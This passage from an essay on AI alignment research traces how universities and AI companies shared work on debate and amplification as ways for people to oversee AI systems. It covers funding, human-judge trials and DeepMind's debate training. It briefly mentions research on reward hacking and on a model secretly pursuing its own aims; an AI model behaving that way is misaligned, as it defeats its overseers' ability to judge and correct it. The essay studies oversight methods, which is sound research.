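- Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

When OpenAI joined the fund, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, told Computer Weekly that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" and that the money would complement OpenAI's internal work (*UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). Her comments are equally compatible with OpenAI valuing debate and with OpenAI preferring that others work on it.

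The fund's future is doubtful. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round of grants (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI has since said on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other grants for academics. Irving and several colleagues have also left for Resolution, so the institute may do less on debate than it did in 2025.

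Trials with people don't need large grants, which probably helps explain why universities could run them. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, so their 400 submissions cost at most $2,000 in payments. In the UCL study, Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of judging paid at $35 an hour, or more than $35,000. Training a Gemini model through debate takes far more computing time than a university can normally buy.

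### Use in training

No AI company appears to have announced that it trained a released model through debate. Kenton and colleagues call the result of their August 2026 study a positive update on whether debate training is feasible, but the study was a research experiment.

The companies had never used debate in their products, so they could not have stopped using it there. The same is nearly true of amplification. OpenAI's models for summarising books came closest to product use, but they were also a research project.

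### The case for the universities

The best argument that universities kept the ideas alive is that debate depends on a claim about human judges, and universities made nearly all the measurements of how people judge debates. About 1,200 people served as judges in the seven university-led studies of debate by Parrish, Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro, Liu and their colleagues. OpenAI's debates between people produced no such measurements, and Anthropic's trial with a chat assistant did not test debate.

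Irving and Amanda Askell had asked for such experiments in 2019. Liu and colleagues present their study as a response to earlier calls to test human judgement under adversarial argument. Carro and colleagues in Buenos Aires tested a more specific proposal, made by both Irving and the UK institute, that several judges could make debate more reliable. They noted that hardly anyone had tested this before.

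University researchers have also shown that they can do this work without the leading AI companies. The Buenos Aires and Brown studies had no authors from those companies. The Buenos Aires team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its debater, but it needed only the access that any customer can buy.

The weakness in this argument is that the trials may not have given companies a reason to adopt debate. In most of them, debate beat an adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. A company deciding whether to pay for debate would want to see it compared with open consultancy, using human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which also tested people as judges, reports no known public test in which a method of scalable oversight had beaten open consultancy under those conditions. Its two studies found no overall advantage from the forms of help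 they gave people.

### The case that the labs never stopped

Another reading is that research on debate moved from one company to others. OpenAI worked on it until about 2020. DeepMind published theory in 2023 and 2025, the large test with model judges in 2024, and the training study in 2026. Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate in 2023, and four of its researchers co-wrote the UCL study a year later. Across the three companies, the longest gap in public work on debate was about two years.

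The theory depended especially on company researchers. In its review of earlier work, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites five papers whose first author is Irving or Brown-Cohen. One of them, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, addresses the problem that human time is limited. It defines debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right decision. The paper proves that this number can be very small, which suggests that people could oversee complex tasks with few judgements.

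Companies also did the large-scale training, which universities could not afford.

The claim that the labs never dropped debate holds only if the companies are counted together. OpenAI published no further debate experiments after its trials with people. Anthropic's public contribution also seems to have shrunk after 2024, apart from its support for the Alignment Project. DeepMind's continued interest may owe a lot to a few people, since Irving brought the idea with him and Brown-Cohen and Kenton carried on after he left. This is a weaker commitment than the claim suggests, although small groups sustain plenty of good research.

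### The case for a joint effort

The UCL study's author list is the clearest evidence that the work was shared. Four of its ten authors list UCL and four list Anthropic. The other two list MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and one of them also worked at Speechmatics, a speech recognition company. Two of the Anthropic authors had second affiliations, with the nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR AI. The last author, usually a senior researcher who supervised the work, was Ethan Perez of Anthropic.

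The methods moved between institutions too:

1. NYU introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate in 2023.
2. Anthropic's trial with Claude 2 that year let debaters quote from the story and checked the quotations.
3. The UCL study adopted both the consultancy comparison and a similar quotation check.
4. DeepMind's 2024 study used consultancy as well, and repeated the UCL test of whether more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judges.
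5. NYU trained its own debaters on transcripts from its human debates and from the UCL study, partly to support research outside the major companies.

DeepMind's 2024 paper built on the university results. Its 2026 paper cites them but draws on them much less. Kenton and colleagues summarise the experiments at NYU and UCL, then list how their design differs from the earlier attempts to train debaters. They also ask whether debate prevents reward hacking, whereas the earlier studies asked whether it raises the judge's accuracy.

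The 2026 university studies have become more separate from the companies' work in the same way. Carro and colleagues cite the DeepMind study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but nobody from DeepMind worked on their trial with people. The research was largely a joint effort between universities and companies in 2023 and 2024, but much less so in 2026.

### Debate and amplification separately

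The evidence suggests that companies and universities divided the work on debate after a period of close cooperation. Companies and former company researchers produced the original idea, most of the theory and the large training run, while universities tested debate on people. Universities came closest to keeping debate alive in 2021 and 2022, when the NYU group ran the main published experiments, though its leader was also working with Anthropic at the time.

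DeepMind would probably have continued its debate research without the university trials, because Irving was already working on debate before they began and the theory he wrote with Brown-Cohen does not depend on them. But the comparisons in DeepMind's 2024 study would have been different. Without the universities, there would also be almost no data on whether ordinary people judge debates well, and the case for debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems would rest mostly on theory and model judges.

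Amplification has had fewer supporters than debate, and neither universities nor companies kept it alive as a research programme. OpenAI's last major experiment with it came out in 2021, Ought turned to its research assistant, Elicit, and Christiano moved on to other work. The university trial by Wen and colleagues tested only one part of the method.

Parts of amplification survived in other projects. William Saunders, who led Ought's last experiment with people, moved to OpenAI, where he and colleagues published work in 2022 on models that write criticisms to help human evaluators. That work is only loosely linked to amplification, but it shares the aim of using AI to make a person a better judge. The UCL study cites the 2022 work as the basis for having one model criticise a draft and another revise it.

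The assumption behind amplification has become more important because companies want AI systems to do alignment research, and people will have to check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, points out that most methods of scalable oversight would check them by splitting hard judgements into smaller ones, some of which may still be matters of opinion. For example, a person might have to decide how much an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether a new system is secretly pursuing its own aims. If that judgement is wrong, so is any safety assessment that relies on it. Splitting helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. Christiano's 2018 experiments left much the same question open. Resolution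 is interested in amplification, so someone may return to it, but there are no results yet.

### Evidence that would separate the answers

Company records would be the most direct evidence. If DeepMind's plans for its 2024 and 2026 studies cited the NYU or UCL results as a reason to go ahead, that would support the view that universities kept debate research going. Plans that predate those results would count against it. Staff numbers by year would also show whether DeepMind had a lasting programme or a few persistent researchers.

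For the joint studies, it would help to know who chose the question, who paid the judges and where each author worked when the design was fixed. Author lists show employers at the time of publication, which can be a year or more later. The timing matters for Bowman because his NYU group's early experiments overlapped with his move to Anthropic.

Future studies can provide evidence too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to write and revise the rules of debates that models judge. If a company changed its rules because of a trial like the one at Brown University, for example by limiting jargon as DeepMind limited length, university work would be shaping how companies train models. If companies began running their own trials with people, the universities would matter less. If university trials became rare once the UK grants ended, that would suggest the trials had relied on government and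 company money more than their author lists show.

Strong evidence about amplification would come from a company that trains a model on answers people assembled from smaller pieces, and then reports whether those people could tell good ways of splitting a question from bad ones.
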